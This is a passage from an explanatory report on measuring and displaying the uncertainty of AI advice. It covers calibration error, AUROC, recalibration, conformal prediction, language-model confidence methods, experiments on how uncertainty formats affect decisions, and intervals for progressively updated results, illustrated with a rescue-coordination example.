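The accuracy of 100 answers is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so chance could easily explain the 2-point gap but could not plausibly explain the 15-point gap. Using finer groups leaves fewer answers in each, which makes the gaps noisier. Because the formula ignores the direction of each gap, this noise adds to the total instead of cancelling out. Error figures from evaluations that used different groupings are therefore hard to compare.

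Averages can also hide poor calibration under particular conditions. If the simulation is right 90% of the time with fresh wind data and 50% with old data, and three-quarters of cases have fresh data, a constant confidence of 80% is perfectly calibrated overall. But it is 30 points too high on nights with old data, when the coordinator most needs a warning. Evaluators should compute calibration error separately for conditions such as fresh and old data.

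### Separating right answers from wrong ones

That constant 80% also doesn't help the coordinator decide which advice to doubt. Calibration only requires the percentages to match actual accuracy on average, so they can be the same for right and wrong answers.

A common measure of this second ability is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. It is 0.59 for the 300 answers above, because 50 of the 92 wrong answers are marked 90%, like most of the right ones. Evaluators can also check how much the error rate falls when users act only on the most confident answers. Here it falls from 31% to 25% if users ignore everything marked 60%, a small benefit for giving up a third of the advice.

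Recalibration means adjusting the scores to fit past results. The simplest method, histogram binning, replaces each score with the accuracy of its group, so 90% becomes 75% and 60% becomes 58%. Temperature scaling instead applies one formula to every score, dividing the logarithm of the odds by a constant called the temperature. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds. A score of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%, and a score of 60% becomes 55%. This scaling reduces the calibration error from 10.7 points to about 1.

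Both methods leave the answers in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.59. Recalibration corrects a misleading number, but better separation requires better information, such as the age of the wind data. The evaluator also has to test the adjusted scores on cases not used in the adjustment, because histogram binning will always look perfectly calibrated on the data it was fitted to.

More elaborate estimates don't always separate answers better. Wang and colleagues report large gains over several established methods, but one of their baselines was entropy, a simple measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. On lung cancer data, their method had an AUROC of 0.835 and entropy had 0.814, a difference well within the variation between runs. On colorectal cancer data, both scored 0.812. A team with little time should probably try entropy first.

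### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, replaces the single percentage with a list of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the designers want a 90% rate and have records of 99 past rescues in which the person's true location became known.

1. Run the simulation on each past rescue and note the share of tracks that ended in the area where the person really was.
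2. Subtract that share from 1 to get a score for how badly the simulation did. If 85% of tracks ended in the right area, the score is 0.15.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. In a new rescue, list every area whose score would be 0.65 or lower, which means every area with at least 35% of the tracks.

The list contains only the north if the tracks split 85 to 15, but both areas if they split 60 to 40. In the second case, the coordinator can see that the simulation has not narrowed the search at the chosen level.

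The guarantee holds because, if the new rescue resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It lands in the first 90 places 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the right area is on the list. (With n past cases, the threshold is the score ranked 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.) The guarantee holds even if the simulation is bad, but the lists will then name both areas most of the time. The method also accounts for some model uncertainty, because it compares forecasts with real outcomes, including those from nights when the wind forecast was wrong.

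This relies on exchangeability, which means the new case could equally well have been any of the old ones. Exchangeability fails if the records come from summer and the rescue is in January, or if someone has since replaced the model of currents. It also fails if the 99 rescues happened during only three storms, because cases from the same storm tend to have similar errors.

Even when the condition holds, the 90% coverage is an average over all rescues. Coverage could be 97% in calm weather and 70% in storms. It can also be lower for the lists coordinators find most useful, which are those that name only one area. If half the lists name both areas, and so are always right, the lists that name one area could be right only 80% of the time and overall coverage would still be 90%.

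A simulation that is still running adds two complications. Scores from finished runs are a poor guide to a forecast based on 60 tracks, so the designers need to stop the past runs at 60 tracks too and compute a separate threshold. The guarantee also covers only one look, at a time fixed in advance. A coordinator who checks every minute and launches as soon as the list shrinks to one area will be wrong more often than the guaranteed error rate, so displays that update during a run need intervals designed for repeated looks.

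### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A simulation at least produces a count. If the coordinator asks a language model how long a person can survive in water at 12 degrees, the answer is a paragraph, and the designer needs a separate way to get a confidence score. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) groups the available methods for producing one into three families.

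A language model generates text in fragments called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. To score the uncertainty of a whole word, Villavicencio and colleagues average the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, convert the average back to a probability and subtract that from 1. The calculation takes little compute, but the score reflects uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. A model that is equally likely to write "six hours" or "about six hours" splits its probability between the two phrasings, even though it has no uncertainty about the figure.

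Stated confidence is an even simpler method, in which the designer instructs the model to add a percentage to its answer. This works even with services that don't provide token probabilities. The percentage is generated text, however, and tends to be too high. Asking the model to reason step by step first can help.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree in meaning. Differences in wording don't count as disagreement, but generating several answers multiplies the computation. The method also shares the weakness of the 1,000 tracks, because a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time, and the perfect agreement will look like certainty.

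The methods can contradict one another. When Villavicencio and colleagues prepared medical answers for an experiment, two of the researchers had to check for answers whose scores gave conflicting impressions. They also kept answers that were confidently wrong, because current methods produce them. So a designer can't assume that any of these scores is calibrated, and has to test it on questions from the actual job.

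The best current evidence on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of difficult factual questions that lets models decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it because most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining, which they argue reinforces overconfidence during training. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

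Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. An upgrade can therefore increase guessing, as it did from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate also varies with settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high.

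These percentages are easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67. It therefore gets about 12% wrong, which is 57% of the questions it fails to answer correctly but only 13% of the full answers it gives. About 7% of Gemini 4 Carbon's full answers at high effort are wrong, but it answers only 58% of the questions correctly and gives no full answer to more than a third. A coordinator might prefer Carbon if they have other sources and Fable if they don't. The benchmark doesn't test whether a confidence percentage shown with each wrong answer would have been low, so it can't replace a calibration check.

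### What miscalibrated scores do to decisions

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when nobody checks whether an AI's displayed confidence matches its accuracy. They asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph from three options. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

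The advice raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 points with the calibrated confidence of 70%, but by only 7.2 points with 80% and 6.5 with 60%. The inflated scores increased over-reliance from 28% to 41% on the researchers' measure, and the low scores increased under-reliance from 73% to 83%. Only about a quarter of the people in the two miscalibrated groups noticed the problem, and their trust ratings were no different from anyone else's. The system in the worked example above, with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 69%, is almost exactly as overconfident as the 80% version here, which improved accuracy by two-fifths less than the calibrated version.

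Telling users that the scores were miscalibrated did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, with 126 new participants, Li and colleagues disclosed whether the scores were too high or too low and gave feedback after each practice task. About three-quarters of the people with miscalibrated scores recognised the fault. Those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often, and accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants had come to distrust the AI's predictions as well as its scores. It is better to correct the scores before release than to show a warning beside them.

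*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They practised with a 94% accurate AI and were then tested without it. Some saw calibrated probabilities, some saw plain verdicts, and some saw probabilities that were too cautious for such an accurate model. Only the people who saw the overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated themselves. Their calibration error fell by 4.6 points, mainly because they gave fewer extreme answers. An accurate, well-calibrated model has to give probabilities near 0% or 100% most of the time, so novices can learn little from it about degrees of doubt.

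But this experiment measured what people had learned once the AI was gone, while Li and colleagues measured decisions made with its help. Cautious scores might suit a training simulator for new coordinators, but would be a poor choice during a rescue, where low scores lead people to reject good advice.

### Fitting confidence to the user's own judgement

Even perfectly calibrated scores can mislead someone who has information of their own. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person becomes more willing to act as either the AI's confidence or their own increases. They prove that in some situations no one who behaves this way can make the best decisions, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a sensible guide.

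A card game that the same researchers later used shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance of red for each of two piles, one with 80% red cards and the other with 40%. Red comes up 60% of the time across the two, so the AI is calibrated. The player sees a sample from one pile, but the dealer has rigged the samples so that the 80% pile looks less red than it is and the 40% pile looks redder. A player who sees a lot of red therefore probably has the 40% pile and would do better to bet on black. Hardly anyone would think of doing that when the sample and the AI both favour red.

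The proposed remedy aligns the scores with the user's confidence. The system records how confident people are before they see the advice, groups past cases by that confidence, and recalibrates within each group. In the game, the AI would show a lower chance of red to the player who had seen a lot of red. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that if the scores are perfectly aligned, a person who trusts higher scores more can make the best decisions.

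Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with 703 players. When players' first guess was poor, those with well-aligned scores ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those with badly aligned scores. But the two groups also saw different samples of cards, which may account for part of the gap. In a fairer comparison, a group that saw the same misleading samples as the badly aligned group but received realigned scores did only 2 points better. The researchers expect a larger gain from finer groups or more data, but they had already used 302 additional players to fit the adjustment.

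No rescue service will have that many comparable cases for each level of a coordinator's confidence. It is more practical to recalibrate separately for a few facts that the coordinator often knows but the simulation lacks, such as whether a ship has reported a change in the wind.

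## Choosing how to show uncertainty

Once someone has checked a confidence score against past results, the designer still has to decide how to show it to the coordinator. The same 60% can appear as a number, a phrase, a row of dots or an amber light, and people act differently on each. No format has performed best across the experiments, and several changed how much people relied on an AI without improving their decisions.

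### What the reader has to do with each format

A percentage takes up little space and makes options easy to compare. But readers have to know what it measures, and "60%" on the coordinator's screen could mean the share of tracks or the chance that the advice is right. They also have to judge whether it is high enough to act on. Sixty per cent is easily enough to choose which area to search first, but it is far too low to rule out the other one.

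A phrase such as "probably north" is quick to read and can include a reason for doubt, as in "probably north, but the wind data is old". However, one coordinator may take "probably" to mean 55% and another 90%.

A frequency, such as "6 of 10 simulated drifts end in the north", shows what the system has counted. Health researchers have recommended frequencies since the 2000s because many people struggle with probabilities. It is less clear whether frequencies help people use AI advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 skin cancer experiment by Cao and colleagues in which frequencies helped people adjust how much they relied on the AI. However, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) cites the same experiment when it calls the evidence inconclusive.

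An interval gives a range of values, often as a shaded band around a forecast line. Readers need to know what share of the possible outcomes the band covers. As a shortcut, they may act whenever the band crosses a limit. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) reports that people in earlier experiments made more cautious decisions with a 95% band than with a 50% band. A designer who chooses the band's width therefore also influences how cautious users are, perhaps without meaning to.

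A quantile dotplot divides the possible outcomes into a small number of equally likely groups and draws one dot for each on a scale. The reader finds the chance that a bus will take more than ten minutes by counting the dots beyond ten. The format needs a numerical scale, so it can't show a choice between diagnoses.

Animated outcomes, also called hypothetical outcome plots, show one possible result after another. Hullman and colleagues found in 2015 that these plots worked better than error bars for judging how reliably one quantity exceeds another. But the viewer has to watch for a while and keep a rough tally, which is a lot to expect during a rescue.

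Drawing many outcomes on one picture avoids the wait. *A General Approach to Visualizing Uncertainty in Statistical Graphics* (Petek, Nabergoj and Štrumbelj, 2025) works out how many to draw. If n outcomes are drawn, the next one is equally likely to take any of n + 1 places in the ranking. Only the lowest and highest places lie outside the range of the drawn outcomes, so the range contains the next outcome with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 90% for 19 outcomes and 95% for 39. If a map shows where 19 simulated drift tracks end along the coast, 90% is the chance that another simulated track would end within their range, not the chance that the person is there.

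When an interface shows a prediction set, such as a list of answers from conformal prediction, the reader has to choose among the answers and remember that the right one is occasionally missing.

Language models make two more formats possible. The interface can show several answers to the same question, which the user has to read and compare. It can also highlight the uncertain words in a single answer, but the user then has to work out whether the fact or only its wording is uncertain.

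### One estimate in three formats

Suppose the simulation has finished and 600 of its 1,000 tracks end in the north. The share varies from 36% to 78% across five plausible wind forecasts. (These numbers are illustrative, as before.) The screen could show a percentage with a range:

> North: 60% of tracks (36–78%, depending on the wind forecast)

It could show a quantile dotplot, in which each dot stands for 100 tracks and the scale is the distance from the line between the two areas:

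| South 2–3 km | South 1–2 km | South 0–1 km | North 0–1 km | North 1–2 km | North 2–3 km | North 3–4 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ● | ●● | ● | ● | ●● | ●● | ● |

Or it could show a prediction set:

> Possible areas: north, south

The percentage shows the coordinator which area to prefer, and the range shows that a wind report could reverse that preference. The dotplot shows the same six-to-four split, but also that two of the ten dots lie within a kilometre of the dividing line. The crew might therefore start near the line and work northwards, a plan the coordinator couldn't get from either of the other displays. The prediction set accurately summarises an unsettled forecast and is a good reason to radio a ship, but it doesn't help the coordinator choose once the helicopter reaches the point where the routes divide.

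### Why reliance can change without better decisions

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises a 2020 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues showed people an AI's confidence in each recommendation. People accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence.

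Showing an AI's confidence can raise or lower a team's score. In a hypothetical set of 100 exercises, the AI is right in 54 of the 60 it marks as high confidence and 26 of the 40 it marks as low, or 80 in all. The coordinator sensibly follows the AI on the 60 and uses their own judgement on the 40. If they are right in only 24 of those 40, the team scores 78, two fewer than if they had always followed the AI. If they have information the AI lacks and get 32 right, the team scores 86. The same display helps only when the coordinator has something better to fall back on, so a low-confidence mark is most useful when it comes with a suggestion, such as whom to call.

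A display can also make people doubt all of the AI's advice equally. Suppose a coordinator has always followed the AI, but a general warning leads them to ignore it in 20 randomly chosen exercises. The AI would have been right in about 16 of these, while the coordinator, who is right 70% of the time, gets about 14 right. The team makes about two more mistakes, but the warning would look successful in a study that measured only over-reliance, because the coordinator now follows less wrong advice.

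### Marking doubt in a written answer

Villavicencio and colleagues tested where to show uncertainty in a language model's answer. They gave 192 people, none of them in medical jobs, eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, and another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and the last saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

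Shading the words increased agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose almost equally for right answers (83% to 89%) and wrong ones (52% to 57%). Because half the answers were wrong, the benefit and the harm cancelled out. A few red words may have made the rest of the text look checked, but the experiment did not test this.

Scoring each step did not change agreement, but it led people to check less. They opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty display, and searched the web for 25% rather than 34%. The researchers suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge reliability without looking elsewhere. However, it did not improve accuracy, which was 66% with no uncertainty display, 65% with scored steps, 65% with shaded words and 62% with a single score. None of these differences was statistically significant.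 People who saw scored steps were also less confident in their own answers.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the level of detail. The word scores came from the model's token probabilities, while the other scores were percentages the model stated itself. The visual format also differed, with red highlights in one case and a diagram in another. The result is best read as a test of how these displays work with the imperfect scores now available, which are still what most designers have to use.

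Designers can also have the model express doubt in words. In a 2024 study, Kim and colleagues added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to a model's answers. Villavicencio and colleagues report that this made people rely less on wrong answers, though the effect was weaker when the phrase was impersonal. Kim and colleagues reported that accuracy rose, but Poelitz and colleagues describe the same study as showing lower acceptance without better accuracy.

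Poelitz and colleagues then examined whether it matters which answers are hedged. In their task, a person describes puzzle pieces to an AI, which picks them out and places them. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which the person could not see the board, and said whether they would accept each placement. The researchers varied what participants saw.

| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
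|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message with a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

Well-placed hedges helped participants about as much as seeing the board, but the researchers could place them only because they knew which moves were wrong. A real system has to rely on its own uncertainty, and in these exchanges the AI's uncertainty distinguished right moves from wrong ones no better than chance. Hedges based on it led people to reject many more right moves but few more wrong ones. Participants who saw the description alone accepted right moves 21.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and adding the AI's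 own hedges cut that difference to 10 points.

The description helped without an estimate of uncertainty because people could compare "the pink spiral with two turns" with what they had asked for. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, similarly found that explanations referring to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%, while the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched. For the coordinator, "based on the 06:00 wind forecast" may therefore be more useful than "I'm not certain". However, participants in the puzzle study were judging recordings and did not face the consequences of accepting a move.

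Showing several answers lets users look for disagreement themselves. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people, nearly all students, three displays of GPT-4's answers to the same question. One display had a single answer, another had ten, and the third had ten with similar passages marked in colour. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on workload, trust or how human the system seemed, but a study this small could easily miss an effect.

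In interviews, some participants said they took agreement among the answers as a sign of accuracy. Another participant took variety as a sign of knowledge, because the model had "the ability to rephrase a lot of things". One question was a logic puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. The paper reproduces a set of ten answers to it, eight of which begin by naming the wrong woman, so a user who went with the majority would have been wrong.

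### Bands, labels and colours

Some of the more encouraging results on uncertainty displays come from public transport. In 2016, Kay and colleagues designed quantile dotplots of bus arrival times for mobile phones. In 2018, Fernandes and colleagues found that dotplots and cumulative probability curves improved people's transit decisions. These decisions suit such displays well because the uncertain quantity is a number, the passenger knows how bad it would be to miss the bus, and the same choice comes up every day.

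Later work with hospital staff suggests that the benefit does not always extend to other displays and jobs. In the nurse-scheduling study, Rollwagen and colleagues tested forecasts of care demand and staff absences with 16 people at a German hospital, 12 of whom planned shifts as part of their job. Each participant used three versions. One showed only the forecast line, another added a shaded 95% band, and the last added a comparison of the previous month's forecasts with what had happened.

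Participants' average confidence in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, was 5.00 with the line alone and 3.94 with the band. With the band and the past forecasts it was 4.44, which was not reliably different from either. Lower confidence could be good if it fell on the uncertain days, but participants often could not tell which days those were, even though an information button explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty. On a score where 1 means finding all the right days with no false alarms, they averaged 0.38 for the days with the most certain demand forecast and 0.31 for those with the least certain absence forecast. They scored at least 0.94 in every version when identifying the days that needed action, which the interface flagged in a separate overview.

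The past forecasts may have helped. With them, participants found 75% of the days with the least certain absence forecasts, up from 44%. But everyone saw this version last, so practice could explain the improvement. Participants also did no better at finding the most certain days. A track record may be worth showing for a separate reason. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin found in 2022 that the accuracy people had observed affected their acceptance of advice more than the AI's stated confidence did.

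A band usually shows only the uncertainty that someone could calculate. Fygenson and colleagues studied the effect of showing a forecaster's own confidence beside the band. A designer might do the same to warn the coordinator about old wind data. Across three experiments, 923 members of the public saw wind forecasts with a 50% band and decided whether to shut off an electrical circuit before strong winds could start a fire. A correct decision earned 5 cents, each shutdown cost 2 cents, and leaving the power on in dangerous wind cost 10 cents. With these payoffs, shutting down is worthwhile when the chance of dangerous wind is above 35%.

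In the first experiment, a caption stating low confidence made people more likely to shut down when the forecast chance was 25%, and less likely when it was 50% or 75%. The outcomes matched the forecast percentages, so both changes went against the payoffs. A caption stating high confidence made little difference except when danger was almost certain. A real warning about the forecast might justify some change, but the researchers leave open how much would be rational. Even so, in an emergency service, a low-confidence label could discourage a coordinator from launching when launching is right. It would be safer to attach the label to an action that reduces the doubt, such as asking a ship about the wind.

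The later experiments replaced the caption with icons or changes to the band. Coloured or blurred icons and coloured or transparent bands influenced decisions in much the same way as text. Transparent icons and a dark "fog" around the band had larger effects when the risk was below the shutdown point and smaller ones above it. People associated red, yellow and green with danger as well as with uncertainty, so an amber "north" might make the coordinator think the north was dangerous. People did not consistently make different decisions at medium and high confidence, which suggests two levels may be enough.

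Colours also show less detail than numbers, which can help or harm. Markus and colleagues had 104 people answer customer emails by choosing from eight templates that an AI had ranked. One group saw decimal scores and the other saw traffic lights. The AI ranked the wrong template first and the right one second for two of the ten emails.

For one of these emails, the wrong template scored 0.50 and the right one 0.24, shown as yellow and red traffic lights. Of the people who saw numbers, 96% chose the right template, compared with 84% of those who saw lights. For the other email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. Here, 88% of the people who saw lights were right, compared with 66% of those who saw numbers. The red light probably discouraged people from choosing the right template, while the two yellow lights probably made them read both. The experiment can't show which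 format is better overall, because it included only two errors and the emails may have differed in difficulty. It does show that the cut-off between colours is a design decision, which designers should test on cases the AI gets wrong.

Uncertainty scores can mislead even expert users. Wang and colleagues showed five medical experts images of blood cells, each with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. The experts accepted wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. But half of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, so the display itself was misleading in those cases. The study also had no comparison without scores, so it cannot show whether the scores made the experts more or less likely to accept errors.

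The experts then saw which parts of the image the uncertainty came from. This tended to lower their confidence in wrong classifications with high uncertainty scores and raise it in correct ones. The effect was mixed for wrong classifications with low uncertainty scores. In four of those responses, the expert became more confident in the wrong classification, explaining that the highlighted areas matched their own doubts.

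### Lists of possible answers

A prediction set shows uncertainty as a list of possible answers, with a longer list signalling more doubt, so people don't have to interpret a probability. How much it helps depends on how well the reader can pick the right answer from the list. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extremes, an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is on the list and a person who picks from the list at random. Suppose every list has two answers and 90% of the lists contain the right one. The expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 45%. Lengthening the lists so that more of them contain the right answer helps the expert but can make the guesser less accurate.

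Real users fall somewhere between these extremes, and experiments with them have had mixed results. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial comparing conformal sets, which grow when the model is less certain, with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal sets. This is good evidence for varying the length of a list, but it does not show that a list is better than a single answer with a confidence score.

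*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) reports a large online experiment with a comparison closer to that choice. On easy images, people shown conformal sets were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, than people shown the model's top answer or a fixed number of top answers. Conformal sets had some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were short, but the coverage guarantee may fail on such images.

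A set does not show which of its answers is most likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that there is therefore no single best way to use one. A coordinator who sees "north, south" might reasonably treat the areas as equally likely, follow a hunch or ask for more information. Showing the share of tracks beside each area would partly resolve this ambiguity.

A designer can also build the list around the people who will use it. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes an algorithm from earlier research that constructs sets to raise human accuracy, and people did better with its sets than with standard conformal ones. Such a list could leave out a possibility that users tend to choose wrongly, but the designer would have to be very sure before hiding a search area from a coordinator.

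### Matching the format to the decision

For the rescue, the best starting point is probably a short phrase that gives a count and a reason for doubt: "North, 6 of 10 tracks. Wind data six hours old: ask a ship." The dotplot can be one tap away, for planning the search once the helicopter is airborne. No experiment has tested this combination with coordinators.

The times in the table are rough judgements, not measurements. The last column is about whether a format improves decisions, which is a stricter test than whether people like it or respond to it.

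| Format | Decision it suits | Time to read | Expertise needed | Evidence that it improves decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Comparing a few named options | Seconds | Some familiarity with probability | Mixed: it changes reliance, but helps only if the person can do better on low-confidence cases |
| Phrase with a reason | An urgent choice in which the user can check the reason | Seconds | Enough to check the reason | Moderate for well-placed hedges, in judgements of recordings; poor for hedges based on a weak uncertainty estimate |
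| Frequency | A single risk, explained to a general reader | Seconds | Little | Weak: researchers disagree about the main experiment |
| Interval or band | Comparing a changing quantity with a limit | Under a minute | Training in reading bands | Weak: people respond to bands, but hospital staff often misread them |
| Quantile dotplot | A number with a deadline or limit | Under a minute | A short introduction | Moderate for transit; untested in emergencies |
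| Animated outcomes | Training and explanation | A minute or more | Little | Weak: better judgements in one study, not better decisions |
| Prediction set | Choosing among many named options | Seconds if the list is short | Enough to tell the options apart | Moderate but mixed: two large experiments, with benefits that depend on the comparison and the case |
| Several sampled answers | Open questions without a deadline | Minutes | Enough to check the answers | Very weak: 19 people and no measurable effect |
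| Highlighted words or scored steps | Finding what to verify in a long answer | Minutes | Knowledge of the subject and time to check | Moderate evidence of no benefit: 192 people, with more agreement or less checking |

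## Showing partial results while a computation runs

Dotplots and prediction sets summarise a final answer, which the coordinator doesn't have for the first ten minutes of the rescue. Until then, the interface has to show how much the current figure could still change. The designer also has to decide what to tell a coordinator who has already acted on an earlier figure.

### From online aggregation to progressive systems

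The basic method comes from database research. Someone who asks for an average over a large table normally sees nothing until the database has read every row. In the late 1990s, Joseph Hellerstein and colleagues developed an alternative called online aggregation. The database reads rows in random order, shows the average so far with a confidence interval, and refines both as it reads more. The user can stop the query at any point.

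People accept such rough answers because the exact ones take so long. Fisher, Popov and colleagues (2012), in *Trust Me, I'm Partially Right*, point out that queries over the largest databases often ran overnight, so analysts never asked questions that seemed likely to take too long. Their prototype, sampleAction, draws a bar chart with error bars and updates it every second. Fisher, Drucker and König (2012), in *Exploratory Visualization Involving Incremental, Approximate Database Queries and Uncertainty*, demonstrate it on a database of US flights. After 56,000 rows, or 0.32% of the data, the chart showed the average delay as between 6 and 12 minutes on Fridays and between 3 and 9 on Saturdays.

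Researchers now call such systems progressive. In *ProGram*, Jung and Jo (2026) surveyed 21 articles on them. Eighteen described systems for a particular task, and developers had mostly written the progressive part from scratch. The ProGram language lets developers specify which data to read, how much to process in each batch, and how often to report. A shared engine then runs the computation and measures how long each batch takes so that it can report on schedule. If a report is due every second and a batch takes 240 milliseconds, the engine reports once 760 milliseconds have passed, because another batch would make the report late.

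ProGram can also keep several views in sync by having them all use the same batches. Otherwise, the coordinator's map might show 400 tracks while the percentage beside it was based on 300. Jung and Jo demonstrated the language by rebuilding two existing systems, but did not test it with users.

Some computations, including many methods for sorting cases into clusters, progress by repeating a step on all the data instead of reading more of it. ProGram handles both kinds, but the intervals below apply only when each new batch adds randomly chosen cases. A half-finished clustering is not a random sample, so there is no standard formula for how much it could still change. The same is true of a half-written answer from a language model.

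### The interval around a running estimate

Suppose that 58 of the first 100 drift tracks end in the north. (All numbers for the rescue are again illustrative.) The standard error is 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 68%. If the share were still 58% after 1,600 tracks, the interval would run from about 56% to 60%. Running sixteen times as many tracks makes the interval a quarter as wide. Partial results are worth showing because most of the visible improvement comes early.

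When a database query estimates the average of a fixed table, the interval can shrink to zero because the computer eventually reads every row. A simulation can always add another track, so it estimates the share that an endless run would produce.

Fisher, in *Incremental, Approximate Database Queries and Uncertainty for Exploratory Visualization* (2011), explains that counts, sums and averages can be estimated well from a sample, while medians are harder to bound. The largest or smallest value can't reasonably be estimated this way, since a single unread row could change it. Averages of very uneven data also settle slowly. On the coordinator's screen, it is safe to show the share of tracks in the north early, but not to say that no track reaches the rocks, because even if none of the first 100 tracks does, the true share could still be as high as 3%.

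### When results arrive in a misleading order

The interval is valid only if the tracks processed so far are a random sample of all the tracks. Fisher warns that this often fails in databases, because rows tend to sit on disk in some order, such as by date.

A simulation can have the same fault. The 1,000 tracks were divided among five wind forecasts, which put 78%, 70%, 64%, 52% and 36% of their tracks in the north. If the program works through the forecasts in that order, the screen shows 78% after 200 tracks, 74% after 400, 71% after 600, 66% after 800 and 60% at the end. At minute 6, when the helicopter reaches the point where the routes divide, the interval runs from 67% to 74%, which excludes the 60% that the screen will show four minutes later.

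The remedy is to shuffle the cases first. In *ParcoursVis*, Assor, Sereno and Fekete (2025) did this for a tool that displays the treatment histories of millions of patients. If the cases had been loaded in date order, the first screens would have shown only treatments that followed older medical protocols. Shuffling takes preparation, and picking single rows at random from a disk is slow. According to Fisher, databases can instead sample random blocks of neighbouring rows, which is much faster but introduces some bias.

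Shuffling may not be enough if several processors run tracks at once and the screen counts each track as it finishes. If tracks that run aground finish sooner and most of the nearby shore is in the south, the early count will overrepresent southern tracks, even though the program started all the tracks in random order. The designer can avoid this by counting tracks in the order they started and holding back any that finish before an earlier one.

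### Looking more than once

Like the guarantee of a conformal prediction set, that of a 95% interval holds only for a single look at a time fixed in advance, even if the tracks are perfectly shuffled. Each further look is another chance for the interval to miss its target. Over five equally spaced looks, the chance of at least one miss is about 14%, rather than the 23% it would be if the looks were independent, because each look includes all the earlier tracks. Over ten looks, one for each minute of the simulation, the chance is about 19%, and with unlimited looks a miss is eventually certain.

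A coordinator who acts as soon as the whole interval is above 50% tends to act when chance has exaggerated the lead.

If the display updates a fixed number of times, the designer can widen every interval by the same factor. Stuart Pocock worked out such factors in 1977 for clinical trials, where doctors check the results repeatedly and may stop early. For ten equally spaced checks, the intervals need to be about 30% wider.

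A confidence sequence removes the limit on looks. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. It is a series of intervals, one for every possible number of tracks, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the target. The coordinator can therefore look at any time, for any reason, and stop whenever they like. One standard version for a share takes the estimate after n tracks and extends it in both directions by

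√[ (n + r) / (4n²) × ln( (n + r) / (0.0025 r) ) ]

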